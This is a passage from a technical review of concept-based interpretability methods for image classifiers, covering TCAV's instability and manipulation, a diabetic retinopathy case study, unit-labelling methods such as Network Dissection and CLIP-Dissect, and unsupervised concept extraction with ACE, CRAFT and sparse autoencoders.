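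Each set of CAVs recognised the concepts well in its own dataset, with average AUCs of 92% and 88%. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". The researchers suspect that this is because the datasets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend using probe images that resemble the model's training data. The labels that another method gives to individual units also changed with the dataset.

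This experiment compared directions, not the TCAV scores computed from them. Two different directions can give directional derivatives with the same sign for most images, but there is no reason to expect this when the directions are nearly at right angles.

The retinopathy study followed the recommendation better than most, because all its probe images were retinal photographs and FGADR was also part of the grader's training data. It could also have computed separate microaneurysm CAVs from FGADR and DDR and compared their scores, since both datasets have enough photographs with microaneurysms (1,424 and 570, respectively). This check is not possible for IRMA and new vessels, because only FGADR has labels for them.

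Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether models rely on the concepts used to explain them. They trained simple classifiers on a network's activations and found that most concepts were harder to recognise than the scenes they were supposed to explain. The median precision, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. All the main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were harder to recognise than a bathroom, so the network is unlikely to identify bathrooms by first detecting those concepts.

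Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe three further ways in which a CAV can differ from its name:

- A CAV belongs to one layer, and CAVs for the same concept in other layers can affect the output differently.
- It can be entangled with another concept, so that "striped" also means "red".
- It can depend on location and represent, for example, stripes on the left of the image.

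They recommend computing CAVs in several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping where in the image a CAV responds. When they applied these checks to a skin cancer classifier, entanglement made the TCAV results uninterpretable, and changing the set of negative images also changed what a CAV meant.

Entanglement is also a risk in retinal photographs. Of the 1,842 FGADR photographs, 1,424 show microaneurysms and 1,456 show haemorrhages, so more than half must show both. The balanced negative sets were a sensible precaution, but Storås and Sundgaard used only one layer.

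### Concepts without a single direction

TCAV assumes that one flat boundary can separate examples with a concept from examples without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) points out that nothing in training pushes a network to arrange its activations this way. Suppose a network sorts animals into tigers, zebras, lions and cows, and the activations for each class form a cluster at one corner of a square. If the two striped animals are at opposite corners, a straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but no straight line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

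Their alternative replaces the CAV with a concept activation region. A classifier with a curved boundary marks out the parts of activation space where examples with the concept are common, which can be several separate clusters. The score, TCAR, is the fraction of a class's examples that fall inside the region.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the fraction of examples in each class that had the concept according to human labels.

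| Dataset | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR is more faithful to the true association between classes and concepts. That is correct, but the comparison favours TCAR because it measures whether the activations of a class contain the concept, which is close to what the human labels record. TCAR does not use the output *h*, so a concept that the final classifier ignores can still score 1. TCAV measures whether a change towards the concept would raise the class score. One of its supposed errors was a high score for yellow wings in American crows, which have black wings. That score is wrong about crows, but it could still correctly describe how more yellow would affect the network's class score.

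A concept region would be a good way to check whether the retinopathy grader represents IRMA in a form that a CAV misses, but it could not show that IRMA affects the grade.

### Scores that change from run to run

A different random set of negatives changes the CAV a little. In the toy example, suppose it moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity of photograph C then changes from 0.2 to −0.2, and the TCAV score drops from 0.8 to 0.6, although the model has not changed.

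Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this effect mathematically and in experiments on images, text and tables, and on models that combine images with text. The variances of the CAV and of the sensitivities fall in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling once *N* is large enough. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to photographs whose true sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity, and the score counts each photograph equally, however small its sensitivity.

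For a stable direction, which is needed to remove a bias from a model, for instance, they advise using as many random examples as possible in one run. They recommend taking the difference between the average activations of the two groups as the CAV, which is about 46 times faster than fitting a classifier. For a stable TCAV score, they advise dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance then falls in proportion to the number of runs. The retinopathy study's use of 20 negative sets fits this advice.

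Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with the practice of splitting the examples, because each run then has a less accurate CAV. They compute one CAV from all the examples and replace the yes-or-no votes with gradual ones:

score = average over the class of Φ(*S(x)* / *τ(x)*)

Here *τ(x)* is the standard deviation of the sensitivity due to the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A sensitivity of zero counts as half a vote, and one far above zero relative to *τ(x)* counts as almost a full vote.

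If *τ* is 0.2 for all five toy photographs, the original CAV gives votes of 1.00, 0.84, 0.84, 0.01 and 1.00 for A to E, and a score of 0.74. The shifted CAV gives a score of 0.66, so the gradual score falls by 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary score.

Under their assumptions, each vote is the probability that the concept truly has a positive effect on that photograph. This version still varies more than an average over several runs. A flatter version of the curve has the same expected value as that average and roughly a third less variance for a single input. These results require sensitivities to be normally distributed and *τ* to be estimated well, so the gradual score is promising but less established than averaging. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice still applies to anyone who keeps the yes-or-no votes.

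Neither repair helps if the positive examples are unrepresentative. Storås and Sundgaard changed the negatives 20 times, but FGADR has only 49 photographs with new vessels, so any set of 45 positives contains nearly all of them. The score for new vessels can therefore be stable from run to run and still reflect some peculiarity of those photographs.

### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who supplies the concept images can also distort the result on purpose. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, made small changes to the pixels of the positive examples, so that the network's activations for them moved towards those of other images. Stripes then no longer seemed to matter for zebras, and corgis seemed important for honeycombs, although the classifier had not changed. The attacker does not need a copy of the classifier, because changes computed on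 one network also removed the stripes result for two networks with different designs.

Another weakness is that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors*. They also constructed CAVs that pushed the scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1. This was a worst case, since they manipulated the direction inside the network, but it shows how much freedom the method leaves to whoever builds the CAV. A hospital that uses TCAV to audit a supplier's grader should therefore choose its own images, both with and without the concept.

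### Replacing the grader with a bottleneck model

For the alternative, Storås and Sundgaard used sequential training. They first fine-tuned the trained grader to predict the lesions, then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the grade from the lesion scores. They trained the six-concept model on FGADR alone. A four-concept model left out IRMA and new vessels, so they could also train it on DDR, DIARETDB1 and IDRiD.

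The first row below shows the ordinary network that TCAV explains. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

| Model | All four graded datasets: accuracy | Balanced | FGADR only: accuracy | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified grader | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Four-concept bottleneck | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
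| Six-concept bottleneck | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

The mix of grades explains much of the low 24.8% accuracy. About 68% of the photographs in the combined data show healthy eyes, so a model that always predicted grade 0 would reach about 68% accuracy and 20% balanced accuracy. In FGADR only 5% of the eyes are healthy, so a model trained on it is probably biased towards predicting disease. If the combined test set has the same mix as the full data, the six-concept model correctly identified at most 37% of the healthy eyes. Its balanced accuracy was only five points below that of the four-concept model.

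On the FGADR test photographs, the balanced accuracy of the grader and the six-concept model differed by only 0.8 points. This is too small to show that either is better. The test set is a tenth of FGADR, about 185 photographs, of which perhaps ten show healthy eyes, so the grade given to a single healthy eye can change balanced accuracy by two points. In plain accuracy, the grader was almost 12 points better.

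The six-concept model correctly identified whether lesions were present in 86.2% of cases, and its predictions followed the clinical criteria about as well as the TCAV scores did. It mainly found microaneurysms in grade 1, everything except new vessels in grades 2 and 3, and new vessels in grade 4. These are counts of predicted lesions, so they cannot show how much each lesion matters for the grade, which TCAV is meant to measure.

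### What corrections added

In one photograph of a grade 4 eye, the six-concept model missed the new vessels and predicted grade 3. Correcting that one concept changed its prediction to grade 4.

Storås and Sundgaard simulated such corrections with Koh and colleagues' percentile rule, using the 1st and 99th percentiles. They report that balanced accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.4%, but they corrected only the photographs that the model had graded wrongly. A doctor doesn't know in advance which photographs these are, and correcting only these couldn't make any correct grade wrong. When they corrected wrong lesion scores throughout the FGADR test set, balanced accuracy rose to 59.0% but plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%, because the corrections made roughly as many right grades wrong as wrong grades right.

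The six concepts are probably too crude for the task. The grade depends on the amount of damage as well as its type, but the labels record only whether a lesion is present. New vessels are the clearest sign of grade 4, but FGADR has 287 grade 4 photographs and only 49 photographs with new vessels marked. For at least 83% of the grade 4 photographs, the model would have to predict the grade from lesions that also occur in grade 3.

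### What a fair comparison would need

The grader learned from about 33,900 photographs, while the six-concept model learned the lesions and how to combine them from about 1,470 FGADR photographs. Storås and Sundgaard point to the shortage of labels as a major drawback of bottleneck models. The shortage matters to anyone choosing a method today, but the results cannot separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effects of less training data and a different mix of patients and cameras. The bottleneck model also started from the grader's weights and so benefited indirectly from the larger dataset, which further complicates the comparison.

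A fair comparison would start both models from the same weights and train them on the same FGADR photographs. It should also include a multitask network, as Koh and colleagues' comparison did. With so few test photographs, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several random splits. Training a small classifier on only the true lesion labels would show whether the six concepts are enough.

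Making the bottleneck model competitive on the combined data would take much more labelling. About 40,500 graded photographs have no lesion labels in this study. Specialists would have to make six judgements for each, or more than 240,000 in total.

### Choosing between them

Storås and Sundgaard advise choosing a method based on the available data and users' preferences. They consider TCAV the best trade-off between performance and explainability for grading retinopathy until larger medical datasets with both kinds of label are available.

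The accuracy results support keeping the grader. But its TCAV score describes how it treats grade 2 eyes in general, so the score is of little use to a doctor who wants to know why one patient received grade 2. The hospital can also get the sensitivity for a single photograph, but its sign is unreliable when the value is close to zero. A bottleneck model instead lists the lesions it found in that patient's eye, and the doctor can check the list against the photograph. That may be worth some loss of accuracy, even though the corrections added little in this study. Storås and Sundgaard compared the explanations only with published guidelines, so it is still unknown how useful ophthalmologists would find either kind.

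For a hospital with a good grader and few lesion labels, TCAV makes most sense as an occasional audit. The hospital should use its own probe images, try more than one layer and average over many negative sets. A surprising score, such as the one for IRMA in grade 2, is then a reason to look for the cause in the photographs.

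## Scene recognition: finding what individual units respond to

TCAV requires the user to choose a class and a concept to test. A developer who takes over a scene classifier, which sorts photographs into classes such as "kitchen" or "ski resort", may have neither in mind and just want to know what the parts of the network represent. If she can read the network's activations but not change the network, she needs a post-hoc method that gives node-concept associations.

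In many image networks, those parts are the units of convolutional layers. Each unit applies one small filter at every position in the picture and outputs a grid of numbers, the activation map, which shows where the unit responds and how strongly. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that labels such units automatically.

### Measuring the overlap

Network Dissection needs photographs with the concepts marked pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into such a collection, called Broden, so the developer doesn't have to label anything herself. Its 1,197 concepts include objects (584), scenes (468), object parts (234), textures (47), materials (32) and colours (11), with some concepts counted under more than one type.

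For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its photograph and highlight the region above the threshold.
3. Compare the highlighted regions with the marked pixels of every concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, added up over the dataset.
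4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's highlighted regions cover 200 pixels. Lamps cover 300 pixels, 120 of them highlighted, and white surfaces cover 2,000 pixels, 150 of them highlighted.

IoU for "lamp" = 120 / (200 + 300 − 120) = 0.32

IoU for "white" = 150 / (200 + 2,000 − 150) = 0.07

The highlighted regions contain more white pixels than lamp pixels, but most white pixels lie outside those regions, so the unit gets the label "lamp". Both concepts score above 0.04, but the single label omits the weaker match, white.

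The cut-off is low, since two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when only about 8% of each overlaps the other. But the method itself can also cause a low IoU. Because a unit can highlight only 0.5% of all pixels, a concept that fills 10% of them can hardly score above 0.05, even if every highlighted pixel lies on it.

### Which concepts appear in which layer

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues examined AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, trained on scenes. The counts below include only units that people could agree on a description for after seeing the image patches that activate the unit most. The last two rows show how often raters accepted a description of these units.

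| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units people could describe | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
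| Human description accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. The automatic labels are most reliable in layer 5, where raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units but 39% for texture units. About 138 of the 256 units in that layer had both a clear meaning and an acceptable automatic label.

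In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) counted the automatic matches in VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset. Instead of hand-marked pixels, they used a segmentation model, which marks objects in pictures automatically, and they highlighted the 1% of positions where each unit responded most strongly. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 objects but slightly more parts (25). Each concept is counted once, even if several units match it.

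One of the 512 units matched "airplane", although the network was trained only on scene classes such as "runway" and "hangar". The unit's IoU was 9%, but a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. A unit with a low IoU can therefore still be a useful detector.

### When one unit is not enough

There is good evidence that single units are a sensible place to look for concepts. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all the units. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can be just as accurate, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The original units therefore match human concepts far better than random mixtures do.

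But the best unit for a concept may still be a poor detector. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found that the best "dog" unit had no overlap at all with the dog in many photographs, often because its activation never passed the threshold. Their method learns a weight *w* for every unit in a layer and combines the highlighted regions:

score at a pixel = *σ*(Σₖ *wₖ* · [unit *k* is above its threshold there])

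The function *σ* maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the concept counts as present if that value is above 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi tested this mainly on an AlexNet trained to recognise objects. For 76–92% of the concepts, depending on the layer, the combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best single unit did. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or covered less than 1% of the image.

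Accuracy in detecting whether a concept was present anywhere in the image levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and up to 50 for most other types of concept. Concepts also share units. For example, one unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

The extra accuracy makes the explanation much harder to read, because "dog" is now explained by a list of 256 weights. The list is still useful for comparing concepts. For example, the weights for "dog" are closest to those for "cat" and "horse". But the developer wants to start from a unit, and Net2Vec starts from a concept and finds the units that encode it.

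### Describing a unit with a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) joins Broden's concepts into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten with the highest IoU, extends each by one more concept and again keeps the best ten.

They applied this to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene classifier. Network Dissection labels one of its units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula combining three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and one combining ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula joins eight terms with OR, among them "bullring", "volleyball court" and "baseball stadium", and excludes football fields and railings with AND NOT.

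The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, which the label "bullring" didn't show. But the reader has to infer this from ten terms, and it isn't clear whether the two exclusions mean anything. Across all units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some improvement is expected, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a short one.

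Mu and Andreas read the ten-term formulas for 128 units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% included at least some unrelated concepts. Units that respond to unrelated concepts are called polysemantic, and they are one reason researchers later became interested in sparse autoencoders. Even a meaningful formula can be hard to interpret. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to describe a unit that detects vertical rails, because Broden has no label for them.

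*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search can miss the best formula overall because it keeps only the best few at each step. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) also object, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, that the formulas describe only the unit's strongest responses. Their version divides the activations into ranges and finds a formula for each, which covers more of the unit's behaviour but gives the developer several formulas to read.

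### Naming units without pixel labels

If the developer's network classified factory floors, Broden would probably lack many of the concepts she needs. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids pixel labels by using the image-text model CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each photograph in an unlabelled collection. It then records the unit's average activation on each photograph and chooses the word that best fits the photographs with the highest activations, penalising words that also fit many other units.

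Oikarinen and Weng tested the names on the final layer of a scene classifier, where each unit's correct name is known because the unit stands for one class. Choosing from Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of 267 units correctly, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Hidden units have no official name, so they judged the descriptions for a random sample of 500 and considered 65.5% a good match. Labelling five layers of a larger network took under four minutes with CLIP-Dissect, over four hours with Network Dissection and more than 14 hours with compositional explanations.

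CLIP-Dissect does not use information about where in the picture a unit responds, which makes simple patterns harder to identify, and it depends on CLIP having learned the subject. Leaving out location is also an advantage for vision transformers, a newer type of network. Lee and colleagues note that units in these networks no longer correspond directly to places in the image.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, does not restrict concepts to a fixed word list. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the method measures how strongly the unit responds. The language model then uses the scores to propose a better concept, and the process repeats ten times. For one unit, this led from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the final names were not in the starting list.

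### Testing whether a description is right

Researchers usually test a description by showing people the images that activate the unit most and asking whether the description fits. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) explain why this test is too lenient. For example, a unit that responds to pets would be active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

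| Description | Share of active pictures that fit (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that are active (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual test measures recall, so "animal" gets a perfect score even though it is too broad. Measuring precision instead would give a perfect score to "dog", which is too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above both.

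Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for 18 measures of description quality. They paired each unit with its best-matching concept, then either deleted half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the description too narrow, or added random labels to double their number, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the checks on image and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every check.

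Only five metrics passed, namely IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall detected the missing labels for 99% of real units and the extra labels for none. This weakens the evidence from the human ratings of Network Dissection reported above, because a label such as "animal" for a dog unit would have satisfied the raters. IoU, which Network Dissection uses to choose its labels, is more reliable.

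Passing is only a minimum requirement. In a second test, the researchers used units with known concepts to check whether each measure ranked right descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect. IoU probably loses some accuracy because it reduces each activation to "high" or "not high".

The choice of measure can change which method ranks first. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for textual descriptions of units, compares a unit's responses to generated pictures of the described concept with its responses to other pictures. On one of its measures, an AUC, LINE scored 0.94 on a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.89, and Describe-and-Dissect, which summarises captions of a unit's top images, scored 0.84. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither of CoSy's measures passes both checks, so they also computed the correlation between each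 unit's activations and a vision-language model's scores for its description. On this measure, Describe-and-Dissect came first (0.057), ahead of LINE (0.036) and CLIP-Dissect (0.024). Errors in the vision-language model's scores lower all three figures, but correlations this close to zero are still a reason to doubt that a short phrase describes most of what a unit does.

A unit's description should also remain stable when the probe photographs change, since the choice of probe dataset can alter an explanation. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) randomly resampled the same probe images 100 times and relabelled the units each time. Network Dissection's labels changed less than CLIP-Dissect's, which were also more abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". They suggest reporting a set of candidate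 labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. They can also calculate a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept, but only by assuming, among other things, that the concept was on the original list. That assumption would fail for the unit that detects vertical rails.

### Whether the output depends on the unit

All these tests measure how a unit responds to the picture. Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited photographs and found that erasing a steam train reduced the activation of a "steam train" unit to almost zero. This is good evidence that the train causes the response, but it doesn't show that the final classifier uses the unit.

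To find out whether the network relies on a unit to recognize a class, the developer can set the unit's output to zero during a test run, which leaves the saved model unchanged. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues did this with the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the developer should check each class separately. An earlier study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), found the same pattern with single units, one of which responded to beds and mattered mainly for bedrooms and hotel rooms.

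Even a large drop in accuracy after removing a unit shows only that the class depends on that unit, not that it depends on the labeled concept. The label "snow" describes the unit's strongest 1% of responses, and its weaker responses may carry other information that the classifier uses. A small drop is hard to interpret because other units may encode the same concept. In VGG-16, for example, more than one unit matched "airplane", so the network could still detect airplanes after losing one of them.

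## ImageNet classifiers: extracting concepts without labels

TCAV tests a concept that the user has chosen, and Network Dissection needs photographs in which people have marked the concepts. A user who has neither a concept in mind nor marked photographs can let an algorithm look for recurring patterns in a classifier's activations, then work out what the patterns mean. Researchers have mostly tried this on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "police van" and "chain saw".

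### Clustering pieces of photographs

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). To find out how a classifier recognises police vans, ACE works as follows:

1. Cut 50 photographs of police vans into segments at three scales, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph. Large segments tend to show whole objects, and small ones show textures. This gives 7,250 segments.
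2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the area around it with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Group the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places 25 centres in activation space and assigns each segment to the nearest one.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that come from only a few photographs, such as a patch of grass behind one van.
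5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the positive examples.

For police vans, the police lettering and the tyres were important, but the asphalt was not. For basketballs, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48. The main advantage of discovery is that it can find concepts, such as jerseys, that someone choosing concepts for TCAV might never have thought of.

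Thirty people tested whether the clusters made sense. They found the odd one out among six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled. They agreed less when describing a cluster in one word, with an average of 56% giving the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head", so two users could draw different conclusions about the classifier from a high TCAV score for that cluster.

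ACE can also return near-duplicate concepts, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea. It discards most segments too, because 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000 of the original 7,250.

### Concept scores and concept directions

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, even if it shows both a wheel and police lettering. Other methods allow a mixture. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, point out that all these methods solve the same problem:

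minimise ‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖²

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one image or piece of an image. Each column of *V* is a concept direction, and each row of *U* holds the concept scores for one image or piece. The product *UV*ᵀ rebuilds the activations as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its score. The methods differ in the constraint they add.

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means (used in ACE) | Each piece has a score of 1 for one concept and 0 for the rest |
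| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are at right angles, and scores can be negative |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No score and no entry of a direction is negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the scores, and only a few are above zero |

Suppose a layer has three activations. A wheel produces (2, 0, 1), lettering produces (0, 2, 1), and a crop with both produces their sum. With two concepts, the methods give these scores:

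| Crop | Activations | K-means | PCA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (2, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Lettering | (0, 2, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Both | (2, 2, 2) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

K-means has to group the third crop with one of the others, here the wheel, which moves that cluster's centre to (2, 1, 1.5) and matches neither crop. PCA reconstructs all three crops exactly, but its directions (up to scale) are (2, 2, 2), "wheel plus lettering", and (2, −2, 0), "wheel minus lettering". NMF also reconstructs the crops exactly, and it recovers the wheel and the lettering as separate parts.

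On real ResNet-50 activations for ten ImageNet classes, NMF had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57, between PCA (0.54) and k-means (0.66). The NMF and k-means directions changed much less than the PCA directions across repeated extractions on different subsets of the images.

### From crops to ranked concepts

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation, 2020) applies NMF to the activations at each position in a photograph and ranks the resulting concepts with TCAV. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) changed both steps. To explain the class "police van", CRAFT starts with photographs that the network classifies as police vans, even wrongly, because the aim is to explain the network, not the human labels. It takes random rectangular crops of these photographs, which avoids ACE's grey filling. It then averages the activations over each crop and uses NMF to find 25 directions. To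 score a new photograph, it keeps the directions fixed and finds the non-negative scores that best rebuild the photograph's activations.

For the class "chain saw", the concepts CRAFT found appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT can also produce a heat map for each concept. In one example, a network classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, and people often wear ski trousers when they shovel snow.

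Late layers often merge several ideas into one direction. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores for it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, who had to find the odd one out among five crops of the same class. The experts' accuracy rose from 70% for concepts to 75% for sub-concepts, and the non-experts' rose from 61% to 67%. Only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant.

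CRAFT measures importance with the total Sobol index, a quantity from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept score by a random number *M* between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score *Y*. The index for concept *i* is

*Sᵢ* = E[Var(*Y* | *M*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

where *M*₋ᵢ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. It is the share of the variation in *Y* that remains, on average, when only concept *i* varies.

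In the toy example, suppose the score for "police van" is the sum of the first and third activations. The wheel then adds 3 and the lettering adds 1, so for the crop with both, *Y* = 3*M*₁ + *M*₂. The variances of the two terms are in the ratio 9 to 1, which gives Sobol indices of 0.9 and 0.1. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1, because both raise the class score.

### Whether the concepts help people predict the classifier

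Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, online participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new images without an explanation. The classifiers' tasks were to tell huskies from wolves (with a bias for participants to discover), distinguish types of leaves, and tell kit foxes from red foxes. Between 22 and 32 people tested each concept method on each task. The table shows their average accuracy over the three rounds.

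| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best of six heat-map methods | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

This prediction test is better evidence than the odd-one-out tests, because a coherent concept that the classifier ignored would not help anyone predict its answers. CRAFT has a large advantage on huskies and wolves, and part of it comes from the heat maps that show where each concept is. On leaves, CRAFT leads the best heat-map method by only one point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with groups of this size. On foxes, people did worse with concepts than without any explanation.

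### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT usually look for a few concepts in one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for thousands of concepts across the whole dataset. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations *a* into concept scores *z*, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

*z* = *σ*(*Wa* + *b*),  *â* = *Vz*

The function *σ* sets negative values to zero. The columns of *V* are the concept directions, usually scaled to length 1, and there are typically more of them than there are activations. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *V* to minimise

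‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ *zⱼ*

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises high scores, so most scores end up at zero. The "TopK" version drops the second term and keeps only the *K* highest scores for each input. Neither loss depends on the classifier's output, so a direction can help rebuild the activations without affecting any class.

The penalty can also change which concepts the SAE learns. In the toy example, once the directions have length 1, the crop with both a wheel and lettering needs a score of 2.24 for each, a total of 4.47. A single direction for "wheel with lettering" would rebuild the same crop with a score of 3.46. If the SAE has enough directions, the penalty therefore favors learning the combination as a separate concept.

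SAEs reconstruct activations well. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, using 2,000 concepts for each. A TopK SAE accounted for 90% of the variation in the activations, compared with 55% and 67% for two variants of NMF.

### Whether the list of concepts is complete

A list of clear and important concepts can still leave out much of what a classifier uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score:

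*η* = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

They measure the first accuracy by training a small network *g* to turn the concept scores back into activations, then running those activations through the rest of the classifier, which is left unchanged. One of their classifiers recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. If it reached 70% from the concept scores alone, completeness would be (0.70 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.77.

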